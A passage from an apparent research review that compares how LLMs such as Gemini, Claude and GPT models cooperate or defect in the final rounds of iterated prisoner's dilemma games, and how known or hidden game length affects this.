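Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54% of the time in the ninth round but never in the last, so the end of the game is the obvious explanation for the drop. This is end-of-episode exploitation, like the late defection by people described earlier. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. GPT-5 Nano defected throughout, so its cooperation could not drop at the end.

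The Claude results are harder to interpret. Affonso contrasts their last-round cooperation with the 10–20% typical of people and suggests that they value cooperation for its own sake. But these models played against fixed strategies, some of which defect often. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. Its average would therefore fall as it learned which opponents defected, even if the approaching end had no effect. Comparing the ninth and tenth rounds against opponents that had always cooperated would separate the effect of the approaching end from the response to defections. The newest models also played each opponent only once per game, so their individual figures are imprecise.

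If players cooperate less in the last round because they know it is the last, hiding the game's length should prevent the drop. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without knowing when the game would end, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The result fits this explanation, but the players could also exchange messages, which may have helped sustain cooperation.

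*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested the same 32-billion-parameter model in a game with a fixed length and in a version with only a stated chance of continuing. The model cooperated more in the uncertain version, but its cooperation did not drop in the last round of the fixed one. It seems to have responded to the general description of the game without working out what to do at the end. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model that cited a 75% chance of the game ending after any round and then cooperated to build trust for later rounds.
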